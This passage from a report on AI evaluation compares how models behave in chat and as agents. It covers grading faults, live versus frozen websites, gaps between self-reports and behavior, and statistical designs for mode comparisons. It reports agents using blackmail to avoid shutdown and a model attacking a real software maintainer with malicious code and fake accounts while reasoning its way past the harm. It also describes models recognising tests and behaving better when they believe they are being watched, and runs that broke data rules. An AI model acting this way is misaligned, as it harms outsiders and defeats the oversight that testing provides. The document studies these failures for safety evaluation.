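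Graders can also mark correct work as wrong. Shi and colleagues report that one grader accepted "0.304" but rejected "30.4 percentage points", although the task didn't specify a format. Another grader required exact text strings that weren't in the instructions. Reviewers rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidate tasks for Harbor-Index as broken. The share may be lower among agentic tasks in general, because a task that nobody can solve is likely to end up among the hardest. A low score on a very hard benchmark may therefore partly reflect faults in the benchmark.

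Technical problems are common too. Kapoor and colleagues found a crashing browser, a missing file or a similar obstacle in about 40% of failed attempts on three benchmarks. An agent that gets past one obstacle may fail at the next, so they couldn't tell how many of those attempts would otherwise have succeeded, and it would be wrong to count them all as successes.

### Simulated and live websites

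An agent can work on the live web or, like the pupils who took ePIRLS, on a simulated one. WebArena uses websites hosted by the testers. In BrowseComp, agents look for facts on the live web, while in BrowseComp-Plus they search a fixed collection of documents. Standardising the search tool isn't enough to make live tests repeatable. Zhu and colleagues note that the fourth version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use, standardises its search tool, but the pages that come back can still change.

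The live web can make a task easier than its designers intended. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents working on AssistantBench came across the official answers online. One agent was looking for the place to eat closest to a state park, among those still open at 11 p.m. on Wednesdays. It found the benchmark's data, which listed McDonald's as the answer. Agents will probably find answers this way more often as a benchmark becomes better known, so scores could rise even if the agents don't improve.

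The live web can also make tasks harder. Another agent failed to find the smallest house sold in a Canadian province, partly because a property website blocked automated visitors. The block has little to do with research skill, but it belongs in a test of web assistants because real users' agents will run into it too. Official answers may also go out of date, for example when a restaurant changes its opening hours. A correct answer then counts as wrong.

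Frozen websites avoid these problems but leave out part of what makes the real web difficult. Comparing published BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus scores can't isolate this effect, because the two benchmarks differ in their search systems as well as their documents. To measure it, testers would have to run the same agent, with the same search tool, on the same tasks several times on live sites and several times on copies saved that day. Zhu and colleagues suggest adding copies from other dates, which would show how much a score depends on the test date.

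Tests on live websites can still support a fair comparison between two agents. If both do the same tasks at about the same time, and the testers repeat this several times, changes to the web should affect them about equally. Comparing this year's scores with last year's is much less reliable, because the websites will have changed along with the agents. To measure progress, testers need either a frozen environment or an old agent they can rerun on today's web.

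## What models say they would do and what they do as agents

An AI model that manages a company's email has the capability to forward a confidential file to a stranger. Whether it does so when a stranger asks is a matter of *propensity*, which means what a model tends to do.

A change of mode can affect a propensity score even more than a capability score, because the two modes may record different things. In a maths test, the model has to solve the problem whether or not it has tools, and it can't pass by claiming to be good at maths. But a question about the confidential file records the model's description of its behavior, while an agentic test records the behavior itself. The model can also give the approved answer to the question without behaving that way.

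### The argument against questionnaires

Many safety tests describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do or which action is right. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that the answers are a poor guide to how agents built on the same model will behave. Relying on the answers means assuming that they generalize from the bare model to the model in a harness, and from the few situations described to the many it will encounter in use.

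Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concentrate on the move to a harness. They list four differences across which behavior would have to stay the same:

- *Inputs.* A questionnaire states the facts that matter, while an agent has to find them among many that don't.
- *Outputs.* A questionnaire usually offers a few ready-made answers. An agent builds its own course of action from small steps, each of which may look harmless.
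- *Interaction.* An agent sees the results of its actions and adapts to them.
- *Internal processing.* The harness adds memory and prompts that encourage planning.

They illustrate the difference in inputs with a model about to be replaced. In the questionnaire, the model reads that a safer version will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it has to answer whether it will. The agent sees colleagues arranging lunch, a fire safety policy, some files, and a cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade. Nobody mentions copying, and the agent has to infer that the email is about its own replacement.

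The listed differences are good reasons to check whether models' answers generalize to what they do as agents, but differences alone can't show that the answers don't generalize. Paper and digital tests also differ in many ways, yet many results carry over from one to the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and the question an open empirical one.

Some of the evidence they cite is also about capability. In one study, access to tools raised a model's accuracy on questions about dates from 3.9% or less to 27.3%. As with the earlier comparisons of questions and agents, this shows that tools change what a model can do, but not that they change what it tends to do. They also argue that nobody would develop harnesses if the bare model's answers already revealed the effects of a harness. But developers build harnesses to get more work out of a model, and would do so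 even if its propensities never changed.

Their stronger point is that models often answer differently when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. If a model answers that it would forward the file under one wording and that it wouldn't under another, at least one of those predictions is wrong. Testers can average the answers over many wordings, but the average is useful only if it tracks how often the model actually forwards files.

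### Refusals in chat and as agents

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's most direct evidence comes from harmful requests. They cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which models usually refused such requests in chat but, as agents, often carried out the same actions, even when no one used a trick to bypass their safety training. Kumar and colleagues found much the same with agents that control a web browser.

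The most likely explanation is that standard safety training uses comparisons between short written replies to short prompts, so a model may learn to refuse in that setting without learning to refuse halfway through a task. An experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which the paper also cites, supports this. They gave a misaligned model standard training from human feedback, and it then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Developers who tested it only in chat would have thought the training had worked.

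In a better-known study, Lynch and colleagues found that agents from all the leading companies resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down, in up to 96% of runs. This is weaker evidence of a mode effect because it describes only what the agents did, not what the models said they would do. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that the gap between moral judgment and behavior "widens sharply" once models act as agents. But the stress tests it relies on put agents under social pressure or gave them conflicting goals, which could produce bad behavior in any mode.

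### Self-reports and behavior in chat

A model's questionnaire answers may fail to predict what it does as an agent, either because agentic work is a different mode or because the model describes itself inaccurately. Comparing self-reports with ordinary chat replies helps separate these explanations, since both are text produced without tools.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with their behavior. Earlier studies had mostly used human personality tests, which may not describe how models differ. Contreras instead wrote 300 items about typical chatbot behavior, such as refusing too readily or adding unwanted disclaimers, and gave each item to each model 30 times. The answers to 100 items formed five stable traits. Each model then replied five times to each of 20 everyday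 prompts. Three AI models rated all 2,500 replies for the same traits, and 151 people rated a sample of them.

The table shows how closely the models' self-reports matched the human ratings. Because those ratings contain some noise, even a perfect questionnaire should correlate with them at no more than √*r*, where *r* is the ratings' reliability.

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings (95% interval) | Highest to expect | Human and AI ratings |
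|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 (−0.21 to 0.46) | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 (−0.54 to 0.23) | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 (−0.49 to 0.16) | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 (−0.33 to 0.47) | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 (−0.18 to 0.70) | 0.56 | 0.53 |

The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings is 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. With only 25 models, the results for single traits are much less certain. The most informative trait is guardedness, or caution, where people saw stable differences between models that the models' own descriptions didn't reflect. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

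Verbosity is the exception, with a correlation of 0.40, about 71% of the highest that could be expected. Models that describe themselves as wordy may therefore come across that way. This seems plausible because unnecessary preambles and offers of help are easy to notice, and there is little reason to expect models to deny them. But the interval for that correlation includes zero, and self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (correlation 0.12).

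As with the ePIRLS scaling, these correlations would not reveal a shared error, such as an exaggeration common to all 25 models.

The study also found that question format had a large effect within the questionnaire. Some items were direct questions about a tendency, and others were scenarios with four possible responses. For the same tendency, the models' rankings on the two kinds of item were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. Since self-reports change with the form of the question, tools and long tasks can't explain all of the mismatch between a model's questionnaire answers and its behavior as an agent.

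#### Tests of sexism, racism and morality

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established human tests of sexism, racism and morality, then compared the scores with the models' behavior in three related chat tasks. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighborhoods to otherwise identical Black and white users, and gave advice on everyday dilemmas.

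Some of the usual checks came out well. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47), as people do, and most answers stayed the same after a light rewording. Answers were less consistent when the answer options were listed in reverse order, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test.

None of the three tests predicted behavior well. The correlations were at best weakly positive, and for sexism and racism they were negative, so models with better test scores tended to show more bias in the tasks. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women triggers a model's safety training but a request for a reference letter doesn't.

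The negative correlations don't show that a good test score is a warning sign. This part of the analysis covered only 16 models, and within model families the larger ones tended to score better on the racism test but give more biased housing advice. Larger models may simply know more about which groups live where. The letter task also counts stereotyped words, such as "warm" for women, so it measures something narrower than the attitudes in the questionnaire.

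Statements and behavior can also differ for good reasons. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire statements into concrete scenarios and found that self-reports poorly predicted both a model's behavior and its rank among models. But it gives the example of a model that says it tends to recommend seeing the other person's side, then advises against this when the other person's opinion is clearly harmful. The model's description of its general tendency may still be accurate.

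*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found only a weak match between stated and enacted values in both humans and models. Perfect agreement would therefore be an unfair standard for AI, but a weak match is a poor basis for a safety claim about either.

### Self-reports and behavior in agentic tasks

*AgentHabit* (2026) comes closer to directly comparing questionnaire answers with agent behavior. It recorded 14 models carrying out everyday tasks and described their behavior on 23 dimensions, such as what an agent does when it can't satisfy all the user's constraints. Each model then answered one multiple-choice question per dimension about its typical behavior. Each question was repeated ten times, with the options in a new order each time.

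The self-reports "only partly reflect observed behavior", and they didn't reliably identify what a model did most often. Partial agreement is better than the near-zero average in Contreras's study. The questions in *AgentHabit* were about specific choices in tasks the models had carried out, and were probably easier to answer accurately than general questions about character. But the two studies differ in so many ways that this explanation is only a guess.

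### The replays of the July 2026 incident

The closest match between the two modes comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization. In July 2026, it was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise in which the model had internet access and had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations.

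In the worst run, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas", as though they were part of the exercise.

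Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this mistaken belief explained the attack. They replayed the run from the point where the model was about to submit the code. They gave the model a summary of its earlier work, as agents often get on long tasks, and as many as 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. Starting with the same information in both versions, the model either continued the task, while another AI model simulated the internet, or answered a direct question about the situation.

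Once it had about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more than half the time that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but its attack rate did not fall. A run counted as an attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared a harmful action against the maintainer. With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. Even allowing for chance, this implies a true rate of at least about 86% in these conditions.

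Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which is worrying, but it had attacked in every run before. The instruction had a large effect, while the facts about the maintainer had almost none. Asking this model about harm would therefore lead evaluators to overestimate how careful it is and to choose the wrong remedy, which is correcting its beliefs.

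#### Why the answers and the actions differed

One possible cause is that the direct question makes the model consider the harm. In the replays, between 11% and 57% of each model's attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The written medical questions helped models in a similar way, by supplying the relevant symptoms, which a doctor would have to ask about.

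Järviniemi and colleagues also find signs of "motivated reasoning". When they asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for thinking the person was simulated. One was the presence of a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep in their projects. All the clearly invalid arguments they found favored the conclusion that would let the attack continue. Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

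The model's stated answers also depended on when in the task the researchers asked. In the runs with all 16 clarifications, they asked the model about the maintainer after every turn, and it increasingly answered that the maintainer was simulated.

The mismatch also depends on the exact question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in conditions where they said an attack would harm a real person. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear for just three of them (Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5).

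The replays all start in the middle of one severe attack, so they measure whether a model continues it. A model may be more likely to continue an attack than to start one, so the replays don't give a general attack rate for any of these models. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore also ran 100 simulated scenarios in which the model's earlier attempts at a cybersecurity task had failed. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

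| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Often attacked in the replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Left out |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Yes |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Yes |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | No |

Several models that often continued the attack in the replays almost never got this far in the new scenarios. Part of the difference comes from the stricter measure, since preparation alone counted in the replays. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because the model reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs. Still, the results fit Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's second concern, that even a test of real agent behavior may not generalize from one situation to another.

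Opus 5.5 is the only model in the main comparison whose answers and actions agreed. It said the attack would harm a real person, and it did not attack in any of 225 replays. Newer training may have closed the gap between what a model says and what it does, or the model may have recognized the test.

### When the format reveals the test

Children who take PIRLS know they are being tested, whether on paper or on screen, but an AI model may recognize a test in one mode and not in another. A questionnaire about ethics usually looks like a test, while an agentic test may look like ordinary work. However, an agentic test also contains far more material that could reveal that it is a test, such as a website that behaves oddly or a computer with traces of the testers' other work. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes, or closed test environments, had identified the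 institute by name and one of its human operators, despite attempts to prevent this.

Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two suspicions a model may have during a test, which can distort results in opposite directions. If the model suspects its surroundings are simulated, it may do things it wouldn't do to real people, and the test will overestimate how often it misbehaves. If it suspects the testers are checking its alignment, it may behave better than usual, and the test will underestimate how often it misbehaves.

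In 2026, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. This makes its 32% attack rate hard to interpret, although the attacks were outside its instructions even in a simulation. The newer Anthropic models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, and this suspicion generally led models not to attack. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement after Mythos 5 is due to better alignment and how much to better recognition of tests.

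A simple calculation shows how serious this can be. Let *a* be the share of runs in which a model recognizes the test. The attack rate that testers observe is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = a\,r_{\text{aware}} + (1-a)\,r_{\text{unaware}}$$

Suppose a model attacks in 20% of runs where it doesn't recognize the test and never attacks when it does. If it recognizes 2% of tests, testers will see an attack rate of 19.6%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognizes 80% of tests, they will see a rate of 4%.

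Excluding runs in which the model mentions a test would not fully solve the problem. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of its runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. It may have recognized some tests without writing this down, or the question may have prompted the idea, as the question about harm seems to have done in the replays.

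Models also make the opposite mistake and treat real situations as simulated. Mythos 5 treated a real maintainer as part of an exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI report in which models expressed the belief that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, where the work was real. They therefore recommend that testers treat harmful behavior as important evidence even when the model's output describes the situation as simulated. That seems right, because a model that wrongly treats real people as simulated may harm them for that reason.

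## Which parts of the PIRLS design carry over, and when a comparison is needed

The basic PIRLS comparison carries over well to AI. Equivalent test takers do the same tasks in two modes, and evaluators measure the difference before correcting for it. The statistics behind the correction carry over less well, because PIRLS averaged over tens of thousands of children, while AI evaluators usually have a handful of models that they can run as often as they like.

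### One model in both modes

AI evaluators can improve on the PIRLS design by giving the same model every task in both modes, since a model in a fresh session retains nothing from earlier ones. They then don't have to assume that two groups are equally able.

This works only if the model is the same in both modes and starts fresh each time. Providers sometimes replace a model without changing its name, chat products may store facts from earlier sessions, and an agent may leave behind files that the next run can read.

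In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) took sensible precautions when they compared ChatGPT's website with OpenAI's API, which lets other software send requests to a model. They used GPT-5.3 Instant in the API to match the website's default, stayed logged out of the website, and collected all 4,812 responses within a week.

### A few related models

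Random sampling let the PIRLS organizers generalize from the pupils they tested to all the fourth-graders in a country. A study of ten AI models has no such population to generalize to. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers haven't agreed on what a representative sample of language models would be, or even on whether one model should count as an individual or a population. Many public models are also closely related.

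In this respect a model is more like a country in PIRLS than like a pupil. A company that uses one model wants to know about that model, just as Portugal's ministry wants to know about Portugal. The average loss of other models may be a poor guide to that model's loss, as the international average was to Portugal's.

In the chemistry experiment by Han and colleagues, the average change in score was a poor guide to the change for individual models. When models had to request their data instead of receiving it all at once, the scores of the eight models listed earlier fell by only 0.5 points on average, but the changes had a standard deviation of 7 points. For a ninth model of the same sort, a 95% prediction interval would run from about −18 to +17 points.

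The next generation of models may also differ from the current one. Newer models lost somewhat less performance than older ones when instructions came in pieces, and targeted training removed most of the loss in some small models. A correction based on last year's models could easily be too large for a model trained heavily on tool use.

Evaluators would therefore have to repeat the comparison for new generations of models, which means keeping the old version of the test working. The comparison stops being useful once every new model gets nearly all the chat questions right, because those questions can't then show how much the models differ in ability. At that point, it's better to start a new series than to extend the old one.

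### Runs vary, and steps depend on each other

Luck matters more in a comparison of a few models than in a national average, which one child's lucky guess hardly affects. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three coding models with two harnesses on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, repeating each configuration ten times. The highest and lowest scores from identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied at a temperature of zero, the setting that makes a model's choice of words least random.

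This matters only for small mode effects. If single-run scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between one run in each mode has a standard error of about 2 points, so a 3-point fall could be luck but a 20-point fall would be obvious. Ten runs in each mode would reduce the standard error to about 0.7 points.

Results on a single task vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, the model Qwen scored 0.80 on an expense reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another, although the testers had reset the software to the same state. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They estimate that distinguishing agents that differ as much as theirs did on this one task would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. A study of average scores therefore needs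 many tasks more than it needs many runs, but a study of how scores on single tasks shift also needs many runs of each task.

The steps within a task are not independent. Bjarnason and colleagues found that identical runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed different strategies. As noted earlier, it makes sense to treat a whole task as one item. Testers who award points for intermediate steps should not count each step as a separate piece of evidence. If *n* tasks have *k* scored steps each, and results within a task correlate at ρ, the steps are worth only about

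$$\frac{nk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent items. With 20 tasks, 10 steps and a correlation of 0.5, the 200 scored steps are worth about 36 items. Tasks on the same simulated website have a similar problem, because a single broken login page can make all of them fail.

### Shifts in single tasks

Linking through items, which PIRLS rejected and TIMSS used, looks even less promising for agentic tests, because translation alone can change the difficulty of many items. Dhar and colleagues found that 34% to 63% of maths problems, depending on the language, had shifted in difficulty relative to English. The average shift was about 0.8 to 1.5 units on the difficulty scale, though noise inflates these figures because it makes even stable problems appear to move. In the simplest item response model, a one-unit increase in difficulty lowers a 50% chance of success to 27%.

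Changing the harness also affects some tasks much more than others. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analyzed nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and estimated an 84% probability that harnesses differ more than models do in which tasks they help with. So a harness can change which tasks get solved without raising the total score.

Linking through the test takers is more suitable because it lets each task shift in its own way. But as with PIRLS, it can't show that both versions measure the same construct.

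### The same task, a related task or a different behavior

Sometimes only the delivery of a task changes, as when a contract moves from the prompt to a file that the model has to open. The model still needs the same facts and must give the same answer, and the testers score it by the same rule. Linking scores from the two versions may then work, provided that the models' scores drop by similar amounts.

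The ChatGPT study fits this case because the website and the API received identical questions. Encarnación and colleagues asked 401 questions from two benchmarks, SafetyBench and BBQ (a test of social bias), three times each in every condition. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark and condition | API | Website | Website minus API (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyBench, no web search | 88.5 | 85.9 | −2.6 |
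| SafetyBench, web search | 80.6 | 84.4 | +3.8 |
| BBQ, no web search | 81.9 | 79.1 | −2.8 |
| BBQ, web search | 77.8 | 75.9 | −1.9 |

The differences are small, but both SafetyBench differences are statistically significant, and their direction reverses when search is on. Adding 2.6 points to the website's score would correct it when search is off but widen the gap when search is on. A link between two modes can therefore fail when another setting changes, even if the questions are the same. The study covers only one model, so it can't show whether others follow the same pattern.

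In other cases, the new task requires many of the same skills but isn't a version of any old question. Fixing a bug in a large program takes the kind of knowledge that programming questions test, but the agent also has to find the right file and check that the repair works. ePIRLS is related to the paper test in a similar way. At most, researchers can use the old scores to predict the new ones, as PACE does, and they need to check the predictions on models they didn't use to build the predictor.

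A change of format can also replace one behavior with another. For a model, saying that it wouldn't forward a confidential file is a different behavior from leaving the file alone. Correcting for difficulty can't make the statement evidence about the action, so testers have to measure the action directly. In the replays of the July 2026 incident, for example, Mythos 5 often said that an attack would harm a real person and continued it anyway.

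The medical consultations are harder to classify because the answer depends on whether the construct is medical reasoning or clinical skill. Testers can usually settle such cases by listing the skills the new version requires and deciding, before they see any results, which belong to the construct.

### Designing a comparison

Suppose a company wants to know why models that answer questions about refunds correctly make mistakes when they handle refunds as agents. It could write four versions of each task, each adding one new demand:

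1. The model receives the customer's records and the refund policy in the prompt and states the correct refund.
2. It receives the same documents as files and has to open them.
3. It has to find the documents among many others.
4. It has to issue the refund in a simulated billing system instead of stating the amount.

If scores fall mainly between versions 2 and 3, searching is the likely problem. The model, effort setting, time limit and standard for a correct refund should stay the same across all versions. The order of the versions can affect the result because two features may interact, as search and the website did in the ChatGPT study. Testers who suspect an interaction should also test the features in other combinations.

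Every model should do every task in every version several times, in random order and within a short period. The testers should put similar effort into the prompts for each version. If they spend a week improving the agent's instructions and an hour on the question, some of the difference between versions will come from that unequal effort.

They should also record refusals, time-outs and invalid answers separately from wrong ones. For example, *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compares Chinese and English questionnaires, and analyzes whether the language changes a model's answers separately from whether the model gives a usable answer.

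Agent runs need a check for rule-breaking too. Ten of 312 runs in one part of Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's study broke the rules about which data the agents could use, and those ten included the seven highest scores. Removing the ten runs hardly affected the spread between the agents' averages, but it greatly lowered the best result.

#### A statistical model

Let $P_{ijm}$ be the chance that model *j* succeeds on task *i* in a single run, with *m* = 0 for the old mode and *m* = 1 for the new one. A model suited to this design is

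$$\log\frac{P_{ijm}}{1-P_{ijm}}=\theta_j-b_i+u_{ij}-m\,(\delta+\alpha_j+\beta_i+\gamma_{ij})$$

The terms outside the brackets describe performance in the old mode:

- $\theta_j$ is the model's ability;
- $b_i$ is the task's difficulty;
- $u_{ij}$ is a particular model's advantage on a particular task, for example because it knows the programming language well.

The terms in brackets describe what changes in the new mode:

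- $\delta$ is the average shift, positive if the new mode is harder;
- $\alpha_j$ is the model-by-mode difference, or how much more than average model *j* loses;
- $\beta_i$ is the item-by-mode difference, or how much more than average task *i* gains in difficulty;
- $\gamma_{ij}$ is any further loss for this model on this task.

The α, β and γ terms average zero. The equation has no separate term for luck because it gives a probability of success, and each repeated run succeeds with that probability.

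If the α values are all close to zero, one correction works for every model on this scale, but if they vary a lot, each model needs its own comparison. Large β values are less of a problem as long as the tasks stay the same, though they mean that a new selection of tasks could have a different average shift. If stronger models have higher α values, the new mode probably separates strong models from weak ones less well, like the less discriminating screen items described at the beginning.

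Models of this kind are well established. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, recommends them as one promising approach and applies them to 22 language models on three question benchmarks. It distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider range of questions it represents. The same distinction applies to mode studies. Testers can estimate the effect on their 200 tasks fairly precisely by repeating runs, but their estimate of the effect on similar tasks in general also depends on which 200 they happened to choose.

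Hardy and colleagues fitted a closely related model to agent leaderboards, with the harness in place of the mode. The leaderboards rarely included repeated runs of the same model, task and harness, so the analysis couldn't separate luck from the equivalent of $\gamma_{ij}$. A planned study can avoid this problem by running each combination more than once.

#### More tasks or more harnesses?

A result from one harness may not hold in another. Hardy and colleagues measure this with *reliability*, the share of the variation in models' scores that reflects lasting differences between the models. With $n_t$ tasks and $n_h$ harnesses, it is

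$$R=\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{MT}^2}{n_t}+\dfrac{\sigma_{MH}^2}{n_h}+\dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_t n_h}}$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models, $\sigma_{MT}^2$ and $\sigma_{MH}^2$ measure how much particular models suit particular tasks and harnesses, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the residual variance. Adding tasks doesn't reduce the harness term, $\sigma_{MH}^2/n_h$, so if $\sigma_{MH}^2$ is as large as $\sigma_M^2$, reliability can't exceed 0.50 with one harness, 0.67 with two, or 0.80 with four.

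On Online Mind2Web, the benchmark of real websites, the estimated reliability for ranking models was 0.148, and infinitely many similar tasks would raise it only to 0.153. Rankings of complete systems, meaning a model together with its harness, were much more reliable, at 0.94 or higher on all nine benchmarks. The estimates for models are rough because six of the nine benchmarks had only two harnesses. Still, for drawing conclusions about models in general, adding a harness would probably help more than adding another hundred tasks.

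#### What it would cost

Running ten models five times on each of four versions of 200 tasks would take 40,000 attempts. Attempts on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost just under $2 each on average, so the study might cost around $74,000, or less if the question versions are cheap. A smaller study with six models, 100 tasks, two versions and three runs would need 3,600 attempts and cost less than $7,000. Its standard error for one model's loss would be at most about 7 points, so the study could detect a 20-point fall but not a 5-point one.

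### A worked example

In this invented example, two models do 200 tasks in chat and 200 as agents, once each.

| | Chat | Agent | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 50% | 30 |
| Model B | 70% | 55% | 15 |
| Average | 75% | 52.5% | 22.5 |

The average shift is 22.5 points, and the two falls differ by 15. If the four results come from independent samples of tasks, the standard error of that difference is

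$$100\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2+0.5\times0.5+0.7\times0.3+0.55\times0.45}{200}}\approx 6.6$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 28 points, so the models probably differ in how much they lose, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. Using the same 200 tasks for both models in both modes would make the estimate more precise. If results on the same task correlated at 0.4 across these four conditions, the standard error would fall to about 5.1.

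Adding the average correction of 22.5 points to the agent scores gives the wrong chat score for both models: 72.5 for model A, which scored 80, and 77.5 for model B, which scored 70. It also ranks model B above model A, the reverse of their chat order, because adding the same number to both scores cannot change their order.

The reversal in the ranking is uncertain. Model A's 10-point lead in chat has a standard error of 4.3, so it is probably real, but model B's 5-point lead as an agent has a standard error of 5.0 and could easily be chance. The data show that model A's chat advantage doesn't carry over in full, but not that model B is the better agent. Reducing the standard error of model B's lead to 2.5 would take about 800 tasks.

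Percentages can also make the same shift look different between models. In the statistical model above, a given shift lowers a score by fewer percentage points near 0% or 100% than in the middle. A shift of one log-odds unit lowers a score of 95% to 87%, but a score of 60% to 36%. This doesn't explain the difference in the example, because model A started higher and still lost more. On the log-odds scale, model A lost 1.39 units and model B lost 0.65.

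Real differences can be even larger. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, the coding model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks with a simple harness called nano-agent and 34.9% with another called R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% with nano-agent and 34.4% with R2E-Gym. Devstral-2 therefore led by 32 points with nano-agent but by less than one with R2E-Gym. These are averages of ten runs on 500 tasks, so luck can't explain the change. DeepSWE-preview's developers had used R2E-Gym during training, which may explain why that model did slightly better with R2E-Gym, but not why Devstral-2 did so much worse.

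### Should testers always compare modes first?

Under a strict rule, evaluators would accept no results from a new mode until they had compared it with the old one. This would protect trends, but it would waste money when nobody needs the old scores. It could also delay useful tests of agents while evaluators study a chat test that people no longer use.

Testing only in the mode of use is the best approach for a company choosing an agent for its own refund system. The company doesn't need to know how the model would do in chat, and a direct test includes any effects of the harness. But the company can't tell from the result whether a poor score comes from weak reasoning or a badly designed tool, and the result may not apply after the company changes its software. A simulated refund system also only approximates the real one.

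Accepting predictions from question scores is the cheapest option. Hardy and colleagues offer some support for predicting from one set of agentic benchmarks to another. They compared models' rankings on four outside benchmarks with two summaries of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, averaged 0.46 for the simple mean score and 0.79 for an estimate that adjusted for the task and the harness. Three of the four comparisons used only six or seven models, so the adjusted estimate's advantage is uncertain. Like PACE's predictions, these predictions are more useful for shortlisting models than for showing that one model meets a safety requirement.

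Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests and to develop tests for AI instead. This is compatible with borrowing the design of the PIRLS study, because they recommend checking measurement invariance, and a mode comparison doesn't require children's reading questions or a scale based on children.

Sühr and colleagues also discuss the view that benchmarks are useful mainly for ranking. When researchers recreated the test sets of two well-known image-recognition benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed but their order stayed the same. Sühr and colleagues accept that such rankings are valuable but add that they are stable only when the models were trained on the same data. Competing language models generally weren't, so the image-recognition result is weak evidence that rankings will stay the same when testing moves from chat to agentic work.

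AI researchers can also change their test takers in ways that school researchers can't. Sühr and colleagues suggest giving models extra training on the test task so that all are similarly prepared. A mode study could briefly train every model on the new format, using unrelated tasks. If the gap between formats disappeared, unfamiliarity with the new format would be a likely cause. This would help explain the original gap, but it wouldn't show that the released model can do the work, because the trained model is no longer the one people use.

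#### Which claims need a comparison

None of these policies suits every purpose, because a mode comparison supports some claims and is irrelevant to others.

| Claim | Is a mode comparison needed? |
|---|---|
| Models have improved since last year, although the test has changed from questions to agentic tasks | Yes. Otherwise the change in scores mixes progress with the effect of the new format. |
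| Model A, tested in chat, is better than model B, tested as an agent | Yes, unless the testers rerun both in the same mode. |
| A model is safe as an agent because it refuses harmful requests in chat | Yes, but testing the agent directly is better. |
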